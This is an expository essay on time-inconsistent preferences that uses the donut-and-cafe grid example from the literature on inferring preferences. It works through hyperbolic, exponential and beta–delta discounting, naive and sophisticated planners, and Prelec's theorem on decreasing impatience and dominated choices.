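# Time-inconsistent preferences and inefficient detours: why a hyperbolic discounter passes a nearer option and ends up worse off

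## The restaurant example and the ideas it needs

Time-inconsistent preferences are preferences that change only because time has passed. A person makes a plan but wants something else when the time comes to carry it out, despite having learned nothing new. Economists and psychologists have used the idea since the 1950s to make sense of overspending, procrastination and broken resolutions to quit smoking. In most of these cases, the person at least gets a smaller pleasure sooner. Sometimes, though, the person gains nothing from the change of mind and ends up with exactly what was available earlier and closer by.

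The standard example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which is about how to infer what people value from their choices. Alice walks through a small grid of streets looking for a meal. The grid has a Vegetarian Cafe and two donut stores, D1 and D2, which sell the same donuts. D1 is nearer to her starting point, and D2 is beside the shortest route to the cafe. Alice passes up D1 and takes that route towards the cafe, but when she gets close to D2, she goes in and eats a donut.

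Alice could have eaten the same donut sooner at D1 if she prefers donuts, or kept walking to the cafe if she prefers that. Her path is poor either way, as Evans and colleagues point out, so no fixed ranking of donuts against a vegetarian lunch will explain it. (This assumes that she knows both stores are open and does not enjoy the walk for its own sake.) Decision theorists call eating at D2 a dominated option because an available alternative gives an outcome at least as good, and gives it sooner. A detour is a path that a shorter one dominates in this sense.

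Dominance makes the example easier to judge than ordinary failures of self-control. Suppose someone plans on Monday to save and on Friday spends the money. An outsider who calls the spending a mistake is siding with the person's Monday preferences over their Friday ones, and it is not obvious why Monday's should win. An outsider can call Alice's donut at D2 a mistake without taking sides, because she missed the lunch she wanted when she set out and walked further than she had to for the donut she wanted later.

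### How delay changes value

To explain the path, we need to describe how an agent compares outcomes that arrive at different times. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent when the agent receives it. Delay is the time between the choice and that moment. A discount function assigns a weight to each delay, which is 1 for no delay and falls as the delay grows. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the weight for its delay and compares the results.

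Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay d a weight of γ^d, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and d is measured in days, each extra day of waiting reduces the weight by 10 per cent, whether that day is tomorrow or next year.

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the value falls with delay. With k = 1, the first day of waiting halves the reward's value, while the thirty-first takes off only about 3 per cent of what remains.

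Economists often replace the hyperbola with quasi-hyperbolic, or β–δ, discounting, which is easier to handle. The weight is 1 for the present and βδ^d for a delay of d periods, with β below 1. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, drew the curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, so the first period of delay reduces the weight by about 41 per cent and each later period reduces it by 1 per cent. The parameter β measures present bias, the extra weight on the present compared with everything later. Setting β to 1 gives exponential discounting.

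Another example from Evans and colleagues, a choice about money, shows how the shape of the discount function matters. An agent with the weight 1/(1 + d) prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The table shows both choices for three agents, counting each dollar as one unit of utility.

| Discount function (d in days) | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
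|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 100 | 65.3 | 44.4 | 48.3 |

The exponential agent prefers the $100 both times. The other two agents prefer the $110 while both sums are a month away, but prefer the $100 once it is available immediately. This switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both get closer is called a preference reversal.

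When a reward is d days away, the hyperbolic agent will wait one more day only for a premium of at least 1/(1 + d), which is 100 per cent today, 10 per cent at nine days and about 3 per cent at thirty. The $110 offers a 10 per cent premium, so the agent plans to wait for it while the $100 is more than nine days away, but prefers the $100 once it is closer than that. The quasi-hyperbolic agent switches only on the day the $100 becomes available.

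The economist Drazen Prelec calls the pattern behind these shrinking premiums decreasing impatience, meaning that a given extra wait matters less the further off it is. The logarithm of a discount function with this property is convex, whereas the logarithm of an exponential function is a straight line. Prelec later linked the property to dominated choices in a theorem.

Money is convenient for examples but slightly misleading, because the models discount pleasures and pains at the time people experience them. Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of the field, that a person who can borrow and lend at some interest rate has reason to discount money at that rate, however that person feels about delayed pleasure. A donut that Alice eats on the spot is closer to what the models describe.

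### Plans that later selves abandon

Time inconsistency means making a plan and later preferring to abandon it although nothing relevant has changed except the time. It arises as readily with unpleasant tasks as with treats. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine asking people on 1 February whether they would rather do seven hours of a disagreeable job on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but that on 1 April most of the same people would be apt to put the job off.

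Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the weight depends on delay alone, only the exponential discount function avoids this. For example, a person in 1956 might plan how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. The second year is one year further off than the first, and still will be when 1957 comes. If each year of delay always reduces the weight by the same proportion, the relative weight of the two years stays the same, and the person keeps to the plan. If the reduction for a year of delay depends on how far away that year is, the relative weight changes as the years approach, and the old plan is no longer the best one.

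A discount rate can vary over time without making preferences inconsistent if each rate is tied to particular calendar years rather than to delay. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes a parent planning in 2008 for an eight-year-old daughter. The parent expects the girl's impatience to change as she grows up, and so uses a discount rate of 10 per cent a year up to 2015 and 5 per cent after that. No reversal follows, because the parent will still agree with these rates in 2014. Preferences would be inconsistent if the parent applied the 10 per cent rate afresh each year to the next seven years. Exponential discounting by delay is therefore sufficient but not necessary for consistent preferences, a point Ericson and Laibson also make.

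To plan, a time-inconsistent agent must predict what it will want later. A naive agent wrongly expects its later selves to rank the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them. O'Donoghue and Rabin give both types identical preferences, so they differ only in what they predict, not in willpower.

At the start of her walk, Alice is some way from both the donut at D2 and the lunch at the cafe, so the difference in delay matters little and she prefers the cafe for its higher utility. She also turns down D1 at this stage, while its donut is still some steps away. Because she is naive, when she imagines walking by D2 she still weighs the donut and the lunch by their distance from her current position. When she gets there, the donut is almost at hand and the lunch is still several steps off. The hyperbola is steep over short delays,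 so she chooses the donut.

Beth, a sophisticated walker with similar tastes, foresees the stop at D2 and takes a longer way round to the cafe. Strotz described two strategies for people with such foresight. One is to commit, by removing or penalising an option in advance so that a later self will not take it. Strotz himself, for example, drew his annual salary over twelve months when he could have drawn it over nine and earned the interest. The other strategy is to give up the ideal plan and choose the best one that the later self will follow. A fully naive agent sees no use for either. Most people probably fall between naive and sophisticated, and Ericson and Laibson describe one such person, who knows about the bias but underestimates it.

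These ideas developed over about sixty years. Exponential discounting became the standard model after Paul Samuelson published an article on it in 1937. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, it succeeded because it was simple and resembled compound interest, although there was no evidence that people behave that way. Samuelson himself called the assumption arbitrary. Strotz then raised the problem that people's later selves may not follow their plans, and guessed that most people are born with a discount curve that overvalues the near future. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, combined that guess with a theory of impulsiveness; the hyperbolic form came from experiments with animals. Ainslie later wrote, in *Annotated Bibliography*, that one implication of the article is that people deal with their own future selves somewhat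 as they deal with another person. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used the β–δ formula in a 1968 paper to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson applied it to conflict within one person, and assumed that the person foresees the conflict. Two years later O'Donoghue and Rabin compared naive and sophisticated people, a distinction that Strotz and Pollak had drawn but done little with.

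### Impatience, inconsistency and dominated paths

Impatience does not explain Alice's story, because both agents in the table are extremely impatient and only the hyperbolic one changes its mind. The exponential agent gives money a month away a weight of about 0.04, and the hyperbolic agent gives it about 0.03.

It is also not always possible to say which of two agents is more impatient. Rasmusen compares an exponential discounter, who multiplies value by 0.92 for each year of delay, with a quasi-hyperbolic one who has β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96. The exponential discounter gives more weight to value three years away, about 0.78 against 0.71, but much less to value thirty years away, about 0.08 against 0.24.

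An exponential discounter on Alice's grid, with the same knowledge and no random slips, would never eat at D2, however steeply she discounts. If she is too impatient for the cafe to be worth the walk, she goes to D1, because she prefers the same donut sooner. If the cafe is worth the walk, she prefers it to D1 at the outset, and so also to D2, which offers the same donut later. Each step towards the cafe and D2 raises the value of both in the same proportion, so she still prefers the cafe when she reaches D2's door.

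Time inconsistency does not guarantee a dominated path either. The agent who planned on $110 but takes $100 today has abandoned a plan, but the choice is not dominated because the smaller sum comes sooner. Without D1, Alice's path would not be dominated either. Her stop at D2 would be an ordinary lapse, in which she chose a donut now over a better lunch later. Her path is wasteful because she had already passed up an identical donut at D1. Beth's preferences reverse just as Alice's do, but she stays out of D2. Even a walker with time-consistent preferences could end up at D2 if she did not know that D1 was open.

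Even a naive hyperbolic walker takes the detour only if the cafe's utility falls within a middle range. If the cafe is hardly better than a donut, she goes straight to D1. If it is far better, she walks past D2 without stopping. In between, she passes D1 for the cafe but then stops at D2.

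## The calculation, step by step

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A donut has a utility of 6 and lunch at the cafe has a utility of 16. Alice multiplies each utility by 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps she still has to walk to get that food. Walking has no disutility apart from the delay, and she eats as soon as she arrives.

D1 is 4 steps from the starting point, D2 is 6 and the cafe is 10. Each step toward the cafe takes her one step further from D1. After 5 steps she reaches a side street. D2 is one step down it, and the cafe is 5 steps straight on.

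### Where Alice changes her mind

At the start, the cafe is worth 16/11, or 1.45, to Alice. The donut at D1 is worth 6/5, or 1.20, and the donut at D2 is worth 6/7, or 0.86, so she sets off for the cafe. The table shows the same calculation at each point on her way, with the remaining distance in brackets.

| Steps walked | D1 | D2 | Cafe | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 (4) | 0.86 (6) | 1.45 (10) | Cafe |
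| 1 | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (5) | 1.60 (9) | Cafe |
| 2 | 0.86 (6) | 1.20 (4) | 1.78 (8) | Cafe |
| 3 | 0.75 (7) | 1.50 (3) | 2.00 (7) | Cafe |
| 4 | 0.67 (8) | 2.00 (2) | 2.29 (6) | Cafe |
| 5 | 0.60 (9) | 3.00 (1) | 2.67 (5) | D2 |

Alice's preference flips at step 5. She turns into the side street and eats at step 6. She could have had the same donut at D1 at step 4.

Every step brings both D2 and the cafe closer, but it raises the value of the nearer one by a larger proportion. Under this weight, a step towards a reward d steps away raises its value by a fraction 1/d. Alice's first step therefore adds a sixth to the value of the donut at D2 and a tenth to that of the lunch. Her fifth step adds a half to the donut's value but only a sixth to the lunch's. Together, the five steps multiply the donut's value to her by 3.5 and the lunch's by 1.83.

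She twice turns down a donut that is four steps away. At the start it is D1, with the cafe ten steps away, and after two steps it is D2, with the cafe eight steps away. A donut four steps away is worth 1.20 to her, which is too little. She gives in only when a donut is one step away.

### Why an exponential discounter stays consistent

Suppose Alice instead discounts exponentially, with weight γ^d. She passes D1 only if the cafe is worth more at the start, which means 16γ^10 > 6γ^4, or γ^6 > 0.375. She stops at D2 only if the donut is worth more at the turning, which means 6γ > 16γ^5, or γ^4 < 0.375.

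No value of γ meets both conditions. Because γ is below 1, γ^4 is larger than γ^6, so if γ^6 is above 0.375 then γ^4 is too. She passes D1 only if γ is above about 0.849 and would stop at D2 only if γ is below about 0.783. If γ is between those two values, she goes straight to D1, although she would walk on to the cafe if she started at the turning.

With γ = 0.9, the lunch is worth 5.58 at the start and the donut at D2 is worth 3.19. At the turning, these values rise to 9.45 and 5.40, but the lunch is still worth 1.75 times as much as the donut.

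### How good the cafe has to be

With the donut still worth 6, the distances determine which cafe utilities produce the detour.

At the start, a cafe of utility V is worth V/11 and D1 is worth 6/5. Alice passes D1 only if V is above 13.2. Below that figure she eats at D1 at step 4, and nobody could fault her route. At the turning, the cafe is worth V/6 and D2 is worth 6/2, so she stops only if V is below 18. Above that figure she walks past D2 and gets the lunch she planned. The detour therefore happens for cafe utilities between 13.2 and 18, or between 2.2 and 3 times the utility of a donut. (A general inequality lies behind these two limits, and the next section takes it up.)

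Within this range, the value of the cafe also determines when she changes her mind. If V is between 14 and 18, she starts to prefer the donut at the turning, as in the table. If V is between 13.2 and 14, she already prefers it after four steps. She takes the same path either way, because the routes to D2 and the cafe are the same until the fifth step.

The range also depends on how steeply she discounts. With the general weight 1/(1 + kd), the lower limit is 6(1 + 10k)/(1 + 4k) and the upper limit is 6(1 + 5k)/(1 + k). The upper limit exceeds the lower one only if k is greater than 0.2. At k = 0.1, for example, she passes D1 only for a cafe worth more than 8.57, but any cafe worth more than 8.18 gets her past D2. If k is positive but no greater than 0.2, her preferences are still time-inconsistent, but she never takes the detour on this map, whatever the cafe is worth.

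This makes k = 1 a strong assumption if steps are short. If each step took a minute, a walker with k = 1 would give a meal 24 hours away less than a thousandth of the weight of a meal now. The example is easier to believe if each step takes longer, or if the donut brings early pleasure and later discomfort, as described below.

### What the map has to look like

The two stores sell the same thing, so only their positions can explain why Alice passes D1 and enters D2. Her route has to stay away from D1 and come close to D2.

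If D1 were three steps from the start instead of four, its donut would be worth 1.50, more than the cafe's 1.45, and she would go there directly. Now suppose D1 is four steps away but just off the street to the cafe, so that after three steps she is one step from it. The donut is then worth 3.00 and the cafe, seven steps away, is worth 2.00, so she gives in. She still abandons her plan, but she eats at step 4, the earliest she could have had a donut.

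She turns off for the donut only if D2 is close to the street and far enough from the cafe. If D2 were two steps down the side street, its donut would be worth 2.00 at the turning against 2.67 for the cafe, and she would walk on. If D2 were still one step off the street but the turning came one step later, the cafe would be only four steps away when she reached the turning. The cafe would then be worth 3.20 against 3.00 for the donut, and she would again walk on.

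*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online tutorial by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, uses a map that meets these requirements with slightly different distances. D1 is 4 steps from the start, D2 is 5 and the vegetarian restaurant is 7. D1 lies to one side, and the first step towards the restaurant leads away from D1. D2 is one step off the street, and the turn-off is three steps before the restaurant. With a donut worth 6 and k = 1, the detour happens only if the restaurant is worth between 9.6 and 12.

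### What Beth does with the same preferences

Beth has the same utilities and discount function as Alice, but she predicts her later choices correctly. She knows that if she takes the short route, she will turn off at step 5 for the donut and won't reach the cafe. She therefore values that route at 0.86, the discounted value of a donut six steps away.

Suppose a 12-step route to the cafe stays well away from both stores. At the start, lunch by that route is worth 16/13, or 1.23, to her, and D1 is worth 1.20, so she takes the longer route. She keeps to it because each step brings the cafe closer while no donut comes within easy reach.

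Beth prefers the safe route to D1 by only a small margin. On a grid, any two routes between the same points differ in length by an even number of steps, so the next longer safe route takes 14 steps. Lunch by that route would be worth 16/15, or 1.07, and Beth would go to D1 instead. If the cafe were worth more than 18, she would correctly predict that she would walk past D2, and would take the short route. Evans and colleagues describe the same alternatives when Beth has no safe route. She goes directly to D1, or takes the short route if the cafe is good enough for her to resist D2.

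The next table compares the two walkers at different cafe utilities when the 12-step route is available. Beth prefers that route to D1 when V/13 exceeds 6/5, or equivalently when V exceeds 15.6.

| Utility of the cafe | Alice eats at | Beth eats at |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13.2 | D1, step 4 | D1, step 4 |
| 13.2 to 15.6 | D2, step 6 | D1, step 4 |
| 15.6 to 18 | D2, step 6 | Cafe, step 12 |
| Above 18 | Cafe, step 10 | Cafe, step 10 |

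If the cafe is worth 15, neither of them has lunch there, but Beth's foresight saves her two steps on the way to a donut. If it is worth 16, her foresight gets her lunch at the cafe, but she too takes a detour, though on purpose, and arrives two steps later than she would have by the short route.

With D2 closed, Beth could take the short route, which is worth 1.45 to her at the start instead of 1.23. She would give up as much as 0.22 units of immediate utility to have the store locked. Alice would give up nothing, because she does not expect to go in.

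### The planning rule

Evans and colleagues write both kinds of walker as one small program. It computes the expected utility, EU, of taking action a in state s, where a state here is a position on the map. The calculation carries a delay d, which records how far in the future the action lies:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the utility the agent gets from the action itself, discounted for the delay. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The delay goes up by one because the next action is one step further in the future. The calculation recurses until it reaches a state where the walk ends.

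To complete the rule, the agent needs a prediction of a′. Let C(s, d) stand for the choice that the agent makes in state s when it evaluates the options at delay d. The two agents differ in one number:

- The naive agent predicts its next action with C(s′, d + 1).
- The sophisticated agent predicts its next action with C(s′, 0).

When either agent moves, it sets d to 0, because the action is happening now. The sophisticated agent, unlike the naive agent, therefore makes its predictions with the same rule it will later follow.

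At the start, each walker imagines arriving at the turning. Alice imagines that her future self will evaluate the options there at delay 5, still counting delays from the start. For that self, the donut is at delay 6 and worth 0.86, while the cafe is at delay 10 and worth 1.45. That self would walk on to the cafe, so Alice values the short route at 1.45.

Beth predicts what she will do by imagining a future self whose delay is back at 0. For that self, the donut is at delay 1 and worth 3.00, and the cafe is at delay 5 and worth 2.67, so she goes into D2. Beth uses the reset delay only for this prediction. She still discounts the result from where she stands now, six steps from the donut, so she values the short route at 0.86 rather than 3.00.

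Alice departs from her plan because she resets the delay at every step. If she reached the turning and kept counting from the start of the walk, she would still value the donut at 0.86 and the cafe at 1.45, and she would finish her plan. Rasmusen argues that this use of relative time, rather than the shape of the curve, is what matters in hyperbolic discounting. On Alice's map both are necessary, since an exponential discounter also resets the delay at every step but never changes her mind.

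The program also allows for slips. An agent follows the softmax rule, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(α·EU). At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it picks the best action more often. The tables here assume an agent that never slips. At the turning, where the two values are 3.00 and 2.67, an agent with α = 1 would go into D2 about 58 per cent of the time, and one with α = 10 about 97 per cent (ignoring any later slips).

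### Pleasure first, discomfort later

So far each meal has had a single utility, but in the model of Evans and colleagues it has two. The person receives an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later. The tutorial describes the first as how good the food tastes and the second as how good the person feels after eating it.

Suppose a donut brings +10 on arrival and −10 one step later. An agent that did not discount at all would see no point in eating it. A hyperbolic agent gives less weight to the discomfort because it comes later, and how much less depends on the distance. With k = 1, a donut d steps away is worth 10/(1 + d) − 10/(2 + d), which gives these values:

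| Steps to the donut | Pleasure | Discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.43 | −1.25 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2.00 | −1.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5.00 | −3.33 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 10.00 | −5.00 | 5.00 |

From a distance, the pleasure and the discomfort nearly cancel. Close up, the pleasure outweighs the discomfort by more, because it is almost immediate and the discomfort is a step further off. As the agent moves from four steps away to one, this donut becomes five times as valuable, whereas the plain donut became 2.5 times as valuable. This donut models temptation better because an agent hardly wants it from a distance.

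The range of cafes that produce the detour becomes much wider. If lunch has a single utility V on arrival, Alice passes D1 when V/11 exceeds 0.33 and stops at D2 when V/6 is below 1.67, so she takes the detour for any V between 3.67 and 10. The upper limit is 2.7 times the lower one, compared with about 1.4 times for the plain donut. The detour also no longer requires steep discounting. On this map, if the amounts of pleasure and discomfort are equal, then for every positive k some values of V produce the detour, although their range is very narrow when k is small.

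Beth responds more strongly as well. If lunch is worth 8, she prefers any safe route of up to 22 steps over the donut at D1, because 8/23 is still more than 0.33.

The split also matters for the tutorial's own map, where the sophisticated walker takes a safe route of 9 steps. With single utilities and k = 1, no one set of preferences produces both the naive and the sophisticated path. Beth would take the long route only if the restaurant were worth more than twice as much as a donut, and at that value D2 would not tempt her on the short one. With the +10 and −10 donut, both paths appear for any restaurant worth between 4 and 6.67. (A steeper hyperbola, with k above 1, would also make room for both, and these figures leave out the small cost that the tutorial attaches to each step.)

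An exponential discounter still does not change her ranking on the way. She values a donut d steps away at 10(1 − γ)γ^d, which is the weight γ^d multiplied by a constant, so the discomfort lowers the donut's value by the same proportion at every distance.

### What changes under β–δ discounting

On Alice's map, the β–δ formula gives a different result from the hyperbola because β–δ discounting is extra steep only between now and the next period.

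At the turning, D2 is one step away. If a period is one step long, the donut is not yet "now", so its weight includes β, as the cafe's does. Alice compares 6βδ with 16βδ^5, and β cancels, leaving the comparison an exponential discounter would make. β also cancels at the start. Like an exponential discounter, she therefore cannot take the detour, however small β is.

Under β–δ discounting, a detour requires a store on the path itself, so that she reaches a point where she can eat a donut immediately and gives it its full weight of 1. Suppose D2 is on the street to the cafe, six steps from the start and four steps before the cafe, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. When she reaches D2, the cafe with a utility of 16 is worth 9.22 and a donut is worth 6, so she walks on. If the cafe's utility is 9 instead, it is worth 4.88 at the start, compared with 3.46 for D1, so she passes D1. When she reaches D2,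 the cafe is worth 5.19 and the donut is worth 6, so she eats the donut. For these values of β and δ, the detour occurs when the cafe's utility is between about 6.4 and 10.4.

The donut tempts Alice only once it counts as "now", so on a walk of ten steps, the length of a period can affect where she eats. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the speaker asks whether the period should be a day, a month or a year, and mentions that there is quite a bit of research on this.

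This calculation uses the original map, where D2 is one step off the street and the cafe is worth 9. "Now" covers everything less than one period away from wherever she is standing, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per period.

| Length of a period | What counts as "now" at the decisive moment | Alice eats at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Neither store when she has to choose | Cafe, step 10 |
| 2 to 4 steps | D2 at the turning, but not D1 at the start | D2, step 6 |
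| 5 or 6 steps | D1 at the start | D1, step 4 |
| 11 steps or more | All three places at the start | Cafe, step 10 |

With periods of seven to ten steps, both stores count as "now" at the start, so the formula doesn't favour the nearer one. Alice's tastes and the streets are the same in every row. Only the modeller's choice of period length differs, and as it changes, her destination changes from the cafe to D2, then to D1, and back to the cafe.

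The hyperbola does not have this problem, because it has no boundary between now and later. If a modeller measures the walk in half-steps, every d doubles and k halves, so every weight stays the same. The size of k still matters, as the limit of 0.2 per step showed, but k is a property of the walker that an experiment could estimate.

### Which self regrets the choice

Alice reaches the bad outcome by passing D1 at the start and then turning off at step 5. A different self objects to each choice.

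Alice has no regrets at the start because she expects to reach the cafe. At that point, she values the short route to the cafe at 1.45, the safe route at 1.23, D1 at 1.20 and D2 at 0.86. She ends up at D2, the option she valued least, and would have objected at the start if she had known this.

At step 2, before D2 has had any effect on her, she already regrets not going to D1. Had she gone there, she would now be two steps from a donut, worth 2.00 to her, while the cafe ahead is worth only 1.78. She would rather be on the other street, but D1 is now six steps behind her and worth only 0.86, so she continues towards the cafe. At step 4 the difference is larger, because she could have been eating a donut worth 6 and is instead on her way to a lunch worth 2.29.

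The self at the turning prefers the donut at D2 to the lunch, 3.00 to 2.67, so it goes in and does not regret it. The D1 donut would already be in the past by then, and the discount function gives weight only to future outcomes. But every earlier self, from the start to step 4, would prefer the donut at D1 at step 4 to the donut at D2 at step 6.

With plain utilities, Alice therefore never regrets her choice after the meal. In the version with two utilities, she regrets it one step after eating the donut, when the pleasure is over and the whole −10 has arrived. An earlier self made the choice, and her self at this step would undo it if it could.

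Beth's foresight does not satisfy all her selves either. After two steps on the safe route, her lunch is ten steps away and worth 1.45, and she too would rather be two steps from D1. After five steps, her lunch is worth 2.00, while Alice is at the turning, one step from a donut worth 3.00. The tutorial notes more generally that if an agent can bind its future selves, the planning self gains from being sophisticated, but the later selves would do better if the agent were naive.

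## What has been proved about dominated choices

Alice takes the detour when the cafe is worth between 2.2 and 3 times as much as a donut. Prelec (2004) derived the general inequality from which those two limits follow in *Decreasing Impatience*. To find out what makes one set of time preferences more inconsistent than another, he compared the situations in which each could lead an agent to a dominated choice.

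### A decision in two stages

In Prelec's problem, an agent decides at two dates. Today it can settle for one outcome or wait. If it waits, after a time τ it chooses between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. Alice's walk has the same form. At the start she either goes to D1 or sets off towards the cafe. If she sets off towards the cafe, she reaches the turning after τ steps and chooses between D2 and the cafe. Let r be the number of steps from the start to D1, and let t and s be the number of steps from the turning to D2 and to the cafe. On her map r = 4, τ = 5, t = 1 and s = 5.

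Write f(d) for the weight at delay d. Alice passes D1 if lunch s + τ steps away is worth more to her than a donut r steps away. She turns off if a donut t steps away is worth more than lunch s steps away. Both requirements fit on one line:

f(s + τ)/f(r) > (utility of a donut)/(utility of lunch) > f(s)/f(t)

So there are utilities that produce the detour exactly when

f(s + τ)/f(r) > f(s)/f(t), with t < r < t + τ.

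There are two reasons for the limits on r. D1 has to be nearer the start than D2 is, because otherwise stopping at D2 would waste nothing. D1 also has to be further from the start than D2 is from the turning, because otherwise anyone willing to pass D1 would also be willing to pass D2. For Alice, the left-hand fraction is 5/11 (0.455) and the right-hand one is 1/3 (0.333). Her donut is worth 6/16 of a lunch (0.375), which lies between them.

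Each fraction is the share of its weight that a reward keeps when its delay grows. From the start, the cafe is six steps further away than D1, and from the turning it is four steps further away than D2. Alice takes the detour because six extra steps that begin far off reduce a reward's weight by a smaller proportion than four that begin close by. An exponential discounter never takes it, because for her six extra steps reduce the weight by a larger proportion than four, wherever they begin. The difference between the two intervals, here two steps, is always the number of steps the detour wastes.

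The inequality also limits how near D1 can be. With Alice's discount function, the left-hand side is (r + 1)/11, which is above 1/3 only if r is more than 2.67. A detour is still possible with D1 three steps from the start, but only if the cafe is worth between 16.5 and 18. If D1 is two steps away, no detour is possible, because any cafe good enough to get her past D1 would also get her past D2.

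Beth's dominated choice is the safe route, which brings her the same lunch later than the short one. If its length is R, Prelec's condition for a sophisticated agent, in the same letters, is

f(R)/f(t + τ) > f(s)/f(t), with R > s + τ.

The right-hand side is the same because the temptation at the turning is the same. The left-hand side compares lunch by the safe route with the donut that Beth knows she would otherwise eat at D2. With R = 12 it is 7/13, or 0.538, and the utility ratio of 0.375 again lies between the two sides. Prelec's problem has only three outcomes, so it excludes D1. Without D1, Beth would accept a safe route of up to 17 steps for a lunch worth 16, and for any safe route shorter than 20 steps, there is a lunch valuable enough to justify it. With D1 on the map, she accepts at most 12 steps, which follows from the earlier calculation.

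### Prelec's theorem

An agent's preferences show decreasing impatience if they meet the following condition for all rewards and delays. When the agent is indifferent between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, delaying both by the same amount never makes it prefer the smaller reward.

Prelec compares two agents by adding a further delay to the larger reward alone and asking how much of it each agent will tolerate. Alice, with k = 1, is indifferent between a donut one step away and a lunch of utility 18 five steps away. If both are moved back three steps, she prefers the lunch until it alone has moved back another six. A walker with k = 0.1 who starts out similarly indifferent tolerates only about one more step, and an exponential discounter tolerates none.

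Prelec's Proposition 1 concerns two discount functions, f and f*, and states that the following conditions are equivalent:

- f shows more decreasing impatience than f*.
- Wherever a naive agent with f* could make a dominated choice, a naive agent with f could too.
- Wherever a sophisticated agent with f* could make a dominated choice, a sophisticated agent with f could too.
- The logarithm of f is more convex than the logarithm of f*. (Formally, ln f(f*⁻¹(e^z)) is convex for z ≤ 0, so that ln f plotted against ln f* gives a convex curve.)

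"Wherever" means at any combination of the four times t, s, r and τ, and "could" means for some utilities. "More" includes the case where the two are equal.

The core of the proof is a change of notation. The donut is one step away at the turning and four at the start, while the lunch is five steps away at the turning and ten at the start. Both are therefore delayed by three steps, and the lunch by a further two, which are the steps Alice wastes. This makes the naive condition the same test that defines more decreasing impatience. If D1 stayed where it is, and D2 and the cafe stayed the same distances from the turning, she could waste up to six steps. The walker with k = 0.1 could waste only about one, so she takes no detour on the original map, which requires two. If D1 were one step further from the start, she would take the detour for a cafe worth between 8 and 8.18.

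The theorem implies that, for the hyperbola 1/(1 + kd), a map that allows the detour at one value of k also allows it at every higher value, because a larger k means more decreasing impatience. On Alice's map, for example, the threshold value of k is 0.2.

Raising a discount function to a power changes how impatient the agent is but not which maps can produce an inefficient detour. If Alice's weight were 1/(1 + d)², she would be much more impatient, and both sides of the inequality would be squared, to 0.207 and 0.111. The detour would still be possible, but only if the cafe were worth between 4.84 and 9 donuts.

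Prelec proved, however, that averaging two different discount functions with equal decreasing impatience gives a function with more decreasing impatience than either. Suppose a couple walk together and use the average of their two weights. One discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.99, so neither would ever take the detour alone. On Alice's map, the two sides of the inequality for the couple are 0.885 and 0.659. With a donut worth 6 and a lunch worth 8, they pass D1 and stop at D2.

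### Steepness, convexity and falling discount rates

Prelec drew three discount functions, A, B and C, to show that two natural measures of inconsistency conflict with each other and with the theorem. One measure is how curved the discount function is, and the other is how quickly the discount rate falls. The discount rate at a given delay is the proportional speed at which the weight is falling there. All three functions are generalised hyperbolas of the form (1 + at)^(−b/a), with a discount rate of b/(1 + at). The values of a and b are 1 and 8 for A, 2 and 6 for B, and 3 and 4 for C.

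| Function | Discount rate at t = 0 | Discount rate at t = 0.3 | Fall | Fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.15 | 1.85 | 23% |
| B | 6 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 38% |
| C | 4 | 2.11 | 1.89 | 47% |

A is the most convex curve, B's discount rate falls by the largest amount, and C's falls by the largest proportion. Prelec then placed three rewards at fixed dates, first a small one, then a large one, and last a middling one. The large reward dominates the middling one because it is better and comes sooner. A sophisticated agent with function C may still choose the middling reward today, because it foresees that it would otherwise take the small one when the time comes. An agent with A or B would never do so at those dates, whatever the utilities of the rewards.

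Simpler cases show that the other two measures don't determine whether a detour is possible. By the Pratt–Arrow measure of convexity, which economists developed to study attitudes to risk, a steep exponential curve is more convex than a gentle one, yet neither ever leads to a detour. To test the fall in the discount rate, suppose Alice's weight becomes 0.8^d/(1 + d). The factor 0.8^d adds the same amount to her discount rate at every delay, so the rate falls by exactly as much as before. But the two sides of the inequality become 0.119 and 0.137, and the detour is no longer possible. Her rate now starts higher, so the same fall is proportionally smaller.

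### Why β alone does not measure inconsistency

In the β–δ model, economists often treat β as the measure of a person's self-control problem. Prelec's result implies that δ matters too. Two β–δ functions have the same degree of decreasing impatience when ln β/ln δ is the same for both. In his example, a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 seems more inconsistent than one with β = δ = 1/2.

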